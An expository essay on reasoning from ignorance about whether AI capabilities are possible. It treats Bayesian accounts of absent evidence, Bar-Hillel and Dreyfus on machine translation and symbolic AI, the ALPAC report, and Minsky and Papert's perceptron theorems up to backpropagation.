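# Reasoning from incomplete theory when judging whether an AI capability is possible

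## What the arguments claim and when not knowing counts as evidence

People often disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could have some capability, such as writing as well as a person or doing original science. Complete theories of these capabilities rarely exist, so some people expect a capability because nothing known rules it out, while others dismiss it because nothing known explains how it could come about. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning an argument from ignorance. Someone who argues this way concludes that a claim is false because nobody has proved or explained it, or that it is true because nobody has disproved it. Logic textbooks have traditionally classed this as a fallacy. Later philosophers and psychologists have treated the ignorance as a kind of evidence, whose strength depends on how likely the ignorance would be if the claim were true and how likely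 it would be if the claim were false.

People make both arguments about human-level language, and *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) reconstructs a version of each. The first starts from the fact that the Earth, a physical system, has produced organisms that talk and write through a physical process. Anyone who thinks that no physical process could do this with a manageable amount of computation must either suppose that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth or give up P ≠ NP, the widely held but unproved conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. The second argument concerns language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. On Guerzhoy's reading, sceptics who say that a language model could never produce a certain piece of writing imply that the mechanism for producing it is unknown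 and probably beyond what such a model could represent. They often do not deny that some computation could produce it.

Both arguments could be correct, even though they seem to contradict each other, because the first is about what physical processes in general can do and the second is about one kind of program.

### Four claims about a capability

A capability is possible in principle if logic, mathematics and the laws of physics do not rule it out, whatever method or resources it would require. It is feasible if a stated method can achieve it with a realistic amount of data, computing power and time. A claim that it is likely by a certain date adds a forecast about money, effort and what people will choose to build, and for this claim the record of past forecasts matters as much as any theorem. A claim that it is already present describes an existing system, which people can test if they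 agree on what would count as having the capability.

If a capability is present in some system, then it is feasible by the method that produced the system, and if it is feasible, it is possible in principle. Neither inference works in reverse. Nguyen recalls in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that the 1956 workshop proposal in which John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" rested on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can "in principle" be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The conjecture doesn't specify a method, cost or date, so someone could accept it and still think that every research programme of the following fifty years would fail.

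Researchers find it no easier to agree about systems that people can already use. Nguyen cites the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who believes that large language models are intelligent and understand language as people do. Nguyen also cites Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, who has said that current systems are not even as smart as a house cat. According to Nguyen, the two men mean different things by "intelligence", and LeCun is mainly concerned with planning, reasoning and knowledge of the world. More testing will not settle such a disagreement until both sides say which meaning they are using.

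People also use "possible" to mean that, for all anyone knows, a thing may be so. P = NP is possible in this sense, since nobody has refuted it. But if P ≠ NP is true, then P = NP has always been impossible in the strictest sense. Adler (1997), in *Arguing from Ignorance*, attributes much of the persuasive force of arguments from ignorance to a shift between weak and strong senses of the word. Such an argument starts from the fact that nobody has disproved a claim and infers that it is possible, then that it deserves serious consideration, and a few steps later that it is reasonable to believe. Adler sides with the juror in the film *Twelve Angry Men* who, on hearing "supposing we're wrong", replies that one may as well suppose the building will fall on his head. At the first step, "possible" need only mean consistent with what we know. At the second it has to mean a live hypothesis, and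 the argument gives no reason for the change.

Adler also explains why the slide is so easy to miss. Listeners expect a remark to be informative, so when they are told that nobody has disproved a claim, they assume this sets it apart, even though the same may be true of thousands of other claims that nobody takes seriously. "Nobody has proved that a machine cannot do this" is open to the same complaint, because it is true of a great many tasks, since impossibility proofs about practical tasks are rare.

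### How language models work, and why theory lags behind them

In most current disputes about feasibility, the method in question is training a neural network. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Engineers train it by repeatedly running examples through it, measuring the error in its output, and having a computer change each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A large language model is a neural network trained first to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text, and usually then to follow instructions and solve problems. The steps by which the finished model translates a sentence or does a sum result from this training rather than from anyone writing them down. People find out what the model can do by trying it, often on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks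 with a scoring rule.

Deep learning, the branch of AI that uses neural networks, has few theories that extrapolate far beyond the conditions in which researchers found them, though some regularities are well established, such as that more computing power tends to improve performance. Nguyen observes that in older sciences, reliable technology typically came out of understanding, as when physics predicts the path of a rocket, whereas modern AI has advanced mainly through large-scale experiment and benchmark results. Although its mathematics and code specify a neural network completely, theory is difficult because the network may have anything from millions to trillions of parameters inside many layers of nested nonlinear functions, and the data are too messy for the clean assumptions that theorems need.

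So it is normal in AI to have no explanation of how a capability would work. This was true of capabilities that arrived as well as those that have not, and anyone who argues from "nobody can explain how it would work" has to account for that.

### Arguments from ignorance

The term "argument from ignorance" goes back to John Locke, who used it in 1690 in a milder sense than modern authors do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* explains, he meant a debater's demand that an opponent either accept the proof offered or produce a better one. Later textbooks use the term for a mistake about what is true, and their stock example is concluding that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they do not.

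*Conceptualizing fallacies* (2002) illustrates the case for calling this reasoning a mistake with two arguments. One is that nobody has proved that God does not exist, so God exists. The other is that nobody has proved that God exists, so God does not exist. They have the same logical form but opposite conclusions, so the form cannot be valid. The opposed arguments about AI are a similar pair.

Walton (1995) argued in *Arguments from Ignorance* that many of these arguments are reasonable even though they are invalid. One of his examples concludes that the chemical quintozene does not harm people because nobody has shown that it does. This is sensible where chemists have run proper tests, because the argument relies on the unstated premise that the tests would have shown any harm. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who study argument as a rule-governed discussion, insist that every genuine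 argument from ignorance is a fallacy. But they exempt a scientist who, after attempts to refute a hypothesis fail, concludes only that nobody has refuted it, and *Conceptualizing fallacies* finds that they and Walton judge particular cases in much the same way.

Walton's premise is all or nothing, and real tests miss things. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, therefore put the matter in terms of probability, and concluded that the textbook examples are weak arguments and not unsound ones. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, illustrate the method with a drug that may be toxic. Write T for "the drug is toxic". Three quantities fix how far a clean test should reassure anyone: the probability of T before the test, the probability that the test shows a toxic effect if the drug is toxic (its sensitivity), and the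 probability that it shows none if the drug is harmless (its selectivity). Bayes' theorem combines them:

P(not T | no effect) = P(no effect | not T) × P(not T) ÷ [P(no effect | not T) × P(not T) + P(no effect | T) × P(T)]

An equivalent method that is easier to use is to turn the initial belief into odds and multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged, and the further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the stronger the evidence. On this account, the argument for ghosts fails because hardly anyone trusts our tests to detect a ghost and because belief in ghosts starts low. Its form can't be the problem, since the drug argument has the same form.

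### When a failed search counts

The same arithmetic applies to the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, shows that the saying is false whenever someone has looked for evidence that would be more likely to turn up if the thing existed than if it didn't. If someone checks the snow around a cabin and finds no bear tracks, that is evidence that no bear came by. It is not evidence for a person who never looked outside, or for someone whose friend sweeps away every track, because they would have seen no tracks either way. Stephens adds that the argument shows only the direction in which belief should move, not the amount, which depends on how good the search was.

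The argument "Nobody has shown that machines cannot do this" is more roundabout, because it goes from the lack of a negative finding to a positive conclusion. In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) asked whether such an argument can ever be sound. They give the example of a staff picnic organiser who, when asked whether Smith is coming, replies, "Smith hasn't said that he's not coming." If nobody has answered the invitation yet, the reply is no evidence that he is coming. If everyone has answered, it shows that he is, and the more people have answered, the stronger the evidence. In their experiment, 72 students rated arguments of this kind about library catalogues, train timetables, hospital notes and newspaper archives. For the library, the students found it more convincing to infer that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue did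 not say it was missing (a mean of 6.2 out of 10) than to infer that it was missing because the catalogue did not say it was there (4.0). These ratings measure persuasiveness and cannot show which inferences are correct, but they fit the idea that people consider how complete the record is. For AI, the corresponding question is how many of those who could have found an obstacle looked for one, and with what tools.

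### The no alternatives argument

Scientists sometimes trust a theory they cannot yet test because they have searched for a long time and found no alternative. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) ask whether this failure is evidence that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning consistent with all past and future observations. The failure is not direct evidence about the phenomena, so they connect it to the theory's adequacy through the unknown number of alternatives that exist. If there are few, scientists are more likely to have found none, and the theory they have is more likely to be empirically adequate.

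The proof needs five assumptions. Once the number of alternatives is known, F carries no further information about T. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives. More alternatives never make it likelier that scientists find none, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely. More alternatives never make it likelier that the theory is adequate. Finally, for at least one pair of numbers that both have some probability, the effects on F and on T are real and not zero. It then follows that

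P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = ½ Σ dⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ)

where yᵢ is the probability of exactly i alternatives, dⱼ the probability of difficulty level j, tᵢ the chance that the theory is adequate given i alternatives, and fᵢⱼ the chance that scientists have found none given i alternatives and difficulty j. The sum runs over all difficulty levels and all pairs of different numbers i and k. In each term the two brackets are either both zero or positive or both zero or negative, so their product is never negative, and the last assumption makes at least one product positive. F therefore raises the probability of T.

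How much F supports the theory is a separate question. Searchers may have found no alternatives because none exist, or because the problem was too hard for them, and F raises the probability of both explanations. Dawid and colleagues concede that F may support the second explanation more than it supports the theory. They suggest checking how earlier theories from the same research programme fared. If those theories also lacked known rivals and went on to pass their tests, there is reason to think that alternatives in that field are few. Tushar Menon has objected that the argument is significant only for someone who starts with contrived probabilities for the number of alternatives. In reply, *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* argues that the required probabilities are plausible in a successful field. *Dawid et al.'s no alternatives argument* objects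 instead that the proof begs the question, since it cannot persuade an empiricist who did not already accept that a theory can gain support without empirical tests.

The point about difficulty applies to AI with little change. If researchers have tried and failed to work out how a neural network could do some task, their failure is some evidence that no mechanism exists. It is also evidence that mechanisms in neural networks are hard to work out, which Nguyen's account of the field gives independent reason to believe.

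### Two worked examples

The numbers in both examples are invented. Each begins from a belief of 50%.

The first argument is that a capability will not arrive because no theory explains it. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 proposed capabilities, 500 later arrive and 500 never do. Of those that arrive, 450 (90%) had no explanatory theory beforehand, and of those that never arrive, 475 (95%) had none. So 450 of the 925 capabilities without a theory arrive, and learning that a capability lacks a theory lowers the probability that it will arrive from 50% to about 49%. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or roughly 0.95, which is close to no evidence. Having a theory would be much stronger evidence than lacking one, because 50 of the 75 capabilities that have one arrive, or 67%.

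The argument would be strong in a field where understanding normally came before working systems. If only 30% of the capabilities that arrive had lacked a theory, the same observation would cut belief from 50% to 24%. The argument's strength therefore depends on how often, in the history of technology, working systems came before an explanation of them.

The argument that a capability is possible because a search has found no obstacle is stronger when the search was more likely to find any real obstacle. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 capabilities face a real obstacle and that the search finds a real obstacle 60% of the time. It finds 300 and misses 200, which leaves 700 capabilities with no known obstacle. Since 500 of those 700 have none, belief that such a capability has no obstacle rises from 50% to about 71%. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5. Belief would rise to only 51% if the search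 found 5% of real obstacles, and to 95% if it found 95% of them.

The 71% depends on two assumptions. The first is that researchers never report an obstacle that isn't there. If they did so for a fifth of the unobstructed capabilities, the figure would be 67%, and a report of an obstacle would no longer be conclusive. The second is the starting probability. Someone who began at 5% would end at only about 12% after the same search. The 71% is also only the probability that no obstacle of the kind people looked for exists. A search that finds no violation of physical law supports the view that a capability is possible in principle, but it doesn't show whether a particular training method would work, or when.

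### What to ask of each case

Arguments about a particular capability usually cite a theorem, an experiment or a run of failures, and the first step is to separate what somebody proved or measured from what they inferred from it. Guerzhoy, whose taxonomy sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of computational limit they invoke, notes that asserting a limit requires a proof, while the claim that there may be a limit is a conjecture or an intuition. If there is a proof, it matters which systems it covers and what it assumes. A theorem about one class of programs may not cover the program in dispute, or the same program with an added tool. Some results depend on unproved conjectures such as P ≠ NP, and others concern the hardest possible inputs and are weak evidence about the inputs people meet in practice. If the argument rests on a gap in theory, its strength depends on how likely that gap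 was if the capability was on its way, compared with how likely it was if not.

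## Machine translation and symbolic AI: the critics of the 1960s

Translation was one of the first non-arithmetic tasks people tried to give computers, and it led to an early argument, from inside the field, that a capability was beyond machines. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician, began work on machine translation at MIT in 1951. A year later, by his own account, he was probably still the only person in the world spending more than half his time on it. By the end of 1958, the equivalent of 200 to 250 people worked on it full time. Bar-Hillel visited most of the American groups that autumn and found many of them aiming for fully automatic translation as good as an experienced human translator's. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, claimed to have an "almost full-fledged demonstration" that nobody could reach this goal, "not only in the near future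 but altogether".

### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel made his case in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), using a short story. A boy called John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel assumed that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing instrument and an enclosure where small children play. Any reader of English picks the enclosure without thinking. He claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same, except by some arbitrary rule that would fail on the next example.

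Most of his colleagues thought that context would solve such problems. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, argued that anyone who can see enough words on either side of an ambiguous word can decide what it means. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only of intelligent readers, because they know things that are not in the text, such as that a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen but small enough to fit inside a playpen. A program that took "inkstand" as a sign that "pen" meant a writing pen would be right about "The pen was in the inkstand" but wrong about "The inkstand was in the pen". Macklovitch (1995) adds that a translator has to reason with the facts about size as well as know them.

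Up to this point the argument is good. It shows that translation sometimes requires knowledge of the world, which the dictionaries and grammar rules of 1960 did not contain. Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why someone couldn't give the machine that knowledge. He answered that the machine would then need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them all. He accepted that a machine might conceivably make the same inferences, but said there was "so far no serious proposal" for getting it to make them when a person would.

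A finite set of rules can yield endlessly many conclusions, so the infinity of facts was not the obstacle. The remaining argument was that no one had made a serious proposal, which was weak evidence that no one ever would, and not proof. The field was less than ten years old, and its members were mostly compiling dictionaries and writing grammar rules. They would probably have had no serious proposal in 1960 whether or not a method existed, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

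Bar-Hillel was not consistent about how much he had shown. The same appendix ends by ruling out fully automatic translation only "for the foreseeable future". Elsewhere in the survey he wrote that machines unable to learn, in a sophisticated sense, would never consistently translate well, which leaves open whether machines that learn could. Seven years earlier, in *Machine Translation* (1953), he had said that the goal would require storage for trillions of bits, programs that improve by learning, or some combination of the two. There he was making a claim about feasibility and specifying what would have to change. A trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, less than many laptops now hold. But in *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962) he called complete automation "wholly utopian" and speculation about learning machines premature at best.

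Bar-Hillel also had a separate, practical argument. He did not know how often sentences like the one about the pen occur, and thought whole articles might contain none. But if they occur at all, a service that promises the quality of a human translator must employ someone to check the output. He also warned against judging progress by the amount of ambiguity already removed, because he expected removing the rest to take many times the effort already spent. If each word of a twenty-word Russian sentence has two possible renderings on average, the sentence can have tens of thousands. A program that leaves only four words open, with three renderings each, cuts that to 3⁴ = 81, even though most of the work remains.

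### The ALPAC report

In 1964 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, was formed to advise the American agencies that paid for the research. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), defined machine translation as going from source text to useful target text by algorithm, with no human translator or editor. The committee found that, by this definition, there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, and that "none is in immediate prospect". After eight years of work, Georgetown University's project had still needed human editors to produce useful translations, and these took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones. In a test with physics documents, people reading unedited machine output were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower than people reading a human translation, and their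 comprehension was 29 percent lower.

The committee also printed sample translations from four systems. In a list of plants that included wheat, peas and beans, two of the systems translated one Russian word as "onion/bow" and left the choice to the reader. The neighbouring words are enough to show that "onion" is correct, so these programs were failing at an easier problem than Bar-Hillel's.

ALPAC thought a sudden success in automatic translation was very unlikely, but said that nobody could rule it out. It also quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, though it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would acquire the basic knowledge they lacked. The committee wanted the science to continue, but it did not expect better practical translation any time soon. It also saw no pressing need for machines when about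 500 translators were looking for work through the government's employment office in Washington.

Accounts of the consequences differ. Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 review of the history of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project cites a standard textbook as saying that the US government cancelled all its funding for translation projects. Lehmann's *Machine Translation Resurrected* also describes an abrupt cut. But Nelson (1967) reported that the agencies had been reducing their spending for four or five years, so the committee probably hastened a decline already under way. The committee's chairman had asked for $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, partly because others feared that readers of the report would stop funding that too.

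### How current systems choose the sense of "pen"

Today's language models translate the story about the toy box correctly without the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel thought necessary. A model turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each of its many layers adjusts the numbers for "pen" based on the other tokens in the passage and their order, so the word ends up with different numbers in a story about a toy box than in one about a signature. The model learns to make these adjustments from its training text, much of which was written by people who know the usual sizes of objects.

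This sentence may well have been in a model's training data, since linguists have quoted it since 1960, and repeating a memorised answer would be the kind of arbitrary procedure that Bar-Hillel excluded. But models also choose the right sense in new sentences built on the same pattern, so the claim that no imaginable program could do this was false. Models still make mistakes in translation, and whether they match a qualified translator on every kind of text is a separate question.

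The successful method came from statistics, an approach that Bar-Hillel had discouraged. In his survey he warned translation researchers against overestimating it, and he doubted that grammars derived from large collections of text would be better than those already in print. His view was reasonable given the word counts that people could make in 1960, but it also applied to one of the few approaches in which a machine might pick up knowledge that nobody had written down.

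### What Dreyfus thought programs left out

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made Bar-Hillel's example part of a much wider critique. RAND, an American research organisation, had hired him to evaluate its AI programme (Brey, 2001). The programme was the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, pioneers of what people now call symbolic AI. In this approach, programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols, and the computer searches through the possible results for a solution. Because the possibilities multiply so quickly, the programs also use heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding what to ignore. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) argued that people handle information in three ways that such programs do not. Dreyfus later expanded the paper into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

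Dreyfus called one of them fringe consciousness. Simon quoted a chess player who first noticed that one of his opponent's rooks was undefended, and only then worked through possible moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a person considers far fewer than 100 positions in choosing a move, too few for the player to have found the rook by checking everything. Dreyfus concluded that cues from all over the board direct the player's attention without the player considering them one by one.

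People can also tell what is essential to a problem from what is accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program planned its solutions to logic problems by working first with the important changes to a formula and setting aside the minor ones. But before it ran, the programmers had sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. In Dreyfus's view, this sorting was the part that required insight.

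The last of the three was tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" can mean pressing close when said to a child in a crowd, or standing a mile away when one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos. People make a phrase only as precise as the situation requires. Dreyfus thought a program must either fix every meaning in advance or try to settle the meaning of each word from all the others, which would be circular.

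From this he derived a forecast for four kinds of activity.

| Kind of activity | Examples | Forecast for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Association, where meaning is irrelevant | Word-by-word translation, memory games | Programmable |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, draughts, reading a typed page | Programmable |
| Complex formal | Chess, go, difficult proofs | Programmable only to a small extent |
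| Non-formal | Real translation, riddles, recognising distorted patterns | Out of reach |

Dreyfus reasoned that if the brain obeys physical laws, someone could in principle write down equations for it and solve them on a digital computer, so physics did not rule out an intelligent machine. But nobody knew the equations, and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long. That left two ways to make a digital computer intelligent, simulating the brain's chemistry or writing explicit rules for each task, and he thought neither would work.

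Trained neural networks take neither route. The idea was known at the time. Muehlhauser records that in 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described attempts to simulate networks of nerve cells. Shannon thought the work important in the long run but expected little from it for a decade or two, because the simulated networks had at most a few thousand cells. Dreyfus quoted Shannon's suggestion that translation and pattern recognition might need a computer in which no single component has a simple, easily described function, which is a fair description of a neural network. But engineers did not have to build a new kind of computer, because an ordinary digital machine can run the network as a program. Each operation is exact, while the numbers it works on can represent degrees of similarity or relevance.

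Dreyfus said that nobody had tried to suggest how a machine could learn to pick out what is essential. The only successful language-learning program he knew of memorised pairs of nonsense syllables. He concluded that learning could not overcome the difficulty, inferring impossibility from the lack of a proposal, as Bar-Hillel had.

### The optimists' grounds

The people Dreyfus criticised had made forecasts of their own. In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A year later he and his colleagues wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs was needed to reach the necessary problem-solving power. His best-known forecast, that machines would within twenty years be capable of "doing any work that a man can do", is usually dated to 1965, though Muehlhauser dates it to 1960.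 Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level intelligence, because the same passage says that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. But Simon made no exception to his claim about what machines would be able to do, and it can be more economical to leave some jobs to people even if machines can do all of them.

He had some evidence. In 1957 a program called the Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a foundational work of logic, and early chess programs could beat a beginner. To extend these results to every kind of work, he had to assume that harder tasks needed more of the same processing. Later results did not support this assumption. Dreyfus reported that Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in 1960, and that the group then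 published nothing about its difficulties for several years. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, later devoted a chapter of his reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, to the accusation of dishonesty, under the heading "Liars?".

Other optimists argued directly from ignorance. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited the first major anthology on AI, saw no reason to suppose that machines would never reach human intelligence, because "no logical argument, no proof or theorem" had shown an insurmountable hurdle. Dreyfus parodied the passage by having a fifteenth-century alchemist say the same about turning any element into any other. The parody is a good objection to treating the argument as a reason to expect success soon, because hardly anyone had looked for a proof of impossibility, and its absence was no guide to how long the work would take.

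### How the critique held up

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh graded Dreyfus's 1965 paper in *AI prediction case study 2*. They described him as an intelligent outsider with no expertise in AI, and judged that he was often right and "right for the right reasons". He had noticed that AI projects tended to begin with quick successes and lofty claims, and then run into unexpected trouble. He correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade, and he understood why ambiguity would be so hard for computers. His main error was to push his predictions to extremes, as in "the boundary may be near". He also failed to foresee that AI researchers would develop new methods. The three graders thought computer scientists in 1965 had good reason to find the paper implausible, but should at least have accepted that some of it might be correct. Muehlhauser also found Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s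 methods largely correct, and noted that the AI community hardly answered them.

Simon's chess deadline passed in 1967, and no computer beat the world champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so Dreyfus was right that human masters play differently, but wrong to think this would keep machines from winning. Computers did not beat a top Go professional until 2016. By the time the three authors graded the forecasts, digital computers could translate most passages at least understandably and had beaten people at the quiz game *Jeopardy!*, which is full of linguistic ambiguity. Language models can now do much of what is listed in the table's non-formal row.

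Whether these results refute Dreyfus depends partly on what he meant by "digital computer". Muehlhauser takes him to mean one programmed with the symbolic methods of the day. Armstrong and his co-authors note that Dreyfus later denied ever having called AI's achievements impossible, but they judge him by what he wrote in 1965. That text mostly supports their reading. Dreyfus wrote that a digital computer lacks tolerance of ambiguity "by definition", and that machines for everyday activities "could not be digital computers". He looked forward to a different kind of machine that could do these things.

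His evidence supported the narrower claim much better. Stalled chess programs, useless translations and missed deadlines are likely if hand-written rules are inadequate, and surprising if the rules are nearly good enough. They are little evidence about digital computers in general, because programs of this kind would have stalled whether or not some other kind could succeed. Simon's evidence had a similar weakness, since a program that proves elementary theorems would exist whether general machine intelligence was twenty years away or a hundred.

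Dreyfus's own comparison with alchemy allows for a goal being reachable by other methods. Chemists did eventually get gold from lead, he wrote, but only after they had given up the alchemists' methods and reached the level of the atomic nucleus. Someone could rightly have concluded from the alchemists' failures that their furnaces would never make gold, but not that lead could never become gold.

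## Neural networks: what theory proved and what was inferred from it

Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus argued mainly from examples and from the failures of existing programs. In the same decade, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved theorems about the limits of the perceptron, an early kind of neural network. The theorems are correct, but many people took them to show that neural networks in general were a dead end, which does not follow and turned out to be false. Statistical theory later led people to expect, also wrongly, that a network with more parameters than training examples would memorise the examples and do badly on anything new.

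### The perceptron and exclusive-or

Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell developed the perceptron in the late 1950s. It answers a yes-or-no question about a picture by running many small tests, each of which gives a 1 or a 0. It multiplies each result by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) gives the example of a seesaw with pebbles at evenly spaced points. Each pebble contributes its distance from the pivot, counted as positive on the right and negative on the left, and the seesaw tips to the right when the total is above zero.

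Training changes only the weights and the threshold. The designer fixes the tests beforehand, often choosing them at random, so the machine has a single layer of adjustable weights. Rosenblatt's group had proved that the training procedure will eventually find weights that give the right answers if such weights exist. Minsky and Papert (1967) noted in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* that the large literature on perceptrons did not address when such weights exist.

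In the task called exclusive-or, the machine has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. If each test depends on only one input, no choice of weights and threshold makes the machine do this. Let the weights be a and b and the threshold be t.

| Inputs | Right answer | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | No | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 and 0 | Yes | a > t |
| 0 and 1 | Yes | b > t |
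| 1 and 1 | No | a + b ≤ t |

Adding the two middle conditions gives a + b > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b > t, which contradicts the last condition. No amount of training can produce weights that satisfy all four conditions.

A small change to the machine lets it solve the task. The designer can add a test that gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, then use weights of 1 for each input and −2 for the test, with a threshold of 0. Adding a second layer also works. One intermediate unit responds when at least one input is 1, another responds when both are, and the output unit gives 1 only when the first responds and the second does not.

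### Parity and connectedness

Minsky and Papert wanted to know how this limit grows with the size of the picture. They defined the order of a question as the smallest k for which some perceptron can answer it correctly for every picture using tests that each depend on at most k points. Exclusive-or has order 2. The question of whether a figure is convex has order at most 3, because a figure is convex unless two of its points have a midpoint outside it, and a single test can check two points and their midpoint.

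Parity is the question of whether the number of black points in a picture is odd, and exclusive-or is the case of two points. The order of parity equals the number of points in the whole picture, so at least one test must depend on every point, which defeats the purpose of combining small tests. The proof uses the fact that parity depends only on m, the number of black points. Averaging the weights over all rearrangements of the points therefore leaves every answer unchanged. If each test depends on at most k points, the averaged total is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. This polynomial must be above the threshold when m is odd and not above it when m is even. For a picture of n points it must cross the threshold n times, and a polynomial of degree k can cross at most k times, so k is at least n.

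The weights are also impractically large. Minsky and Papert considered tests that each check whether every point in some set is black, and required a clear gap between the weighted totals for pictures with odd and even numbers of black points. The average weight on tests of 20 points must then exceed 2²⁰, or about a million, in magnitude.

They also proved that no fixed order is enough to decide whether a figure is connected (all in one piece) as the grid of points grows. On a 100 by 100 grid, some tests would have to depend on many hundreds of points. *Perceptrons* includes a simpler proof for machines whose tests each cover only a small region. A long figure in two pieces can be joined by a change at either its left end or its right end, but making both changes leaves it in two pieces. No test covers both ends, so the change at the left adds the same amount to the total whatever is at the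 right. As with exclusive-or, if either change alone lifts the total above the threshold, both together lift it further, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

These theorems apply only when the machine must be right about every possible figure, the designer fixes the tests before training, and each test is limited in how many points it depends on or how far apart those points are. They don't cover a machine that is right about most figures but not all. They also don't cover the Gamba perceptron, which *Perceptrons* itself describes. Each of its tests is a small perceptron that may depend on the whole picture, so in today's terms it is a two-layer network.

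The 1967 paper contains a formula that solves parity with two layers. It builds any function of the number of black points by combining units, each of which responds when at least a given number of points are black. For parity, the output weights alternate between +1 and −1, and a picture of 100 points needs 100 intermediate units, each an ordinary perceptron. A network that computes parity was therefore possible in principle, but nobody had a satisfactory way to train such networks.

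Rosenblatt's colleague David Block questioned whether the tasks mattered. In a 1970 review, quoted in Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), he replied that Rosenblatt was trying to approximate human perception, and that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. This is a fair point about the perceptron as a model of the eye, but a weaker defence of it as a general-purpose computing device, because an ordinary program can easily decide both parity and connectedness by working through the picture step by step.

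### The judgement on many layers

Near the end of the book, Minsky and Papert discussed networks with several layers. They saw "no reason to suppose" that any of the perceptron's attractive features, including its simplicity and its learning theorem, would carry over to these networks. They called for research to test "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and allowed that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem.

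None of their theorems supports this judgement, and they did not claim otherwise, but they did have some evidence for it. By their account, perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons and related machines, which usually did well on very simple problems but rapidly got worse on harder ones, and larger machines were not much better. Researchers had also looked for an adequate way to train several layers and had not found one. But this search had lasted only about a decade, on computers that could run only tiny networks, so it would probably have failed by 1969 even if a good method existed. Block thought the potential of perceptrons was "still mostly unexplored", and the evidence fitted his view at least as well as theirs.

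The difficulty was working out which weights caused an error. With one layer, it is easy to see which weights pushed the total the wrong way. A unit in a middle layer has no known correct output to compare against. Its output also jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, so a small change in its weights usually has no effect.

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the method that made such training practical. It replaces the jump with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight slightly changes the final output. The computer can then use the chain rule of calculus, working backwards from the output layer by layer, to calculate how changing each weight would affect the error, and so which way to adjust it. Over many repetitions, the middle units come to represent useful features of the task. In an earlier report, *Learning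 Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained small networks on exclusive-or and parity, and concluded that Minsky and Papert's pessimism had been misplaced. Paul Werbos had already described the central idea in his 1974 doctoral thesis, five years after *Perceptrons*, but few people noticed.

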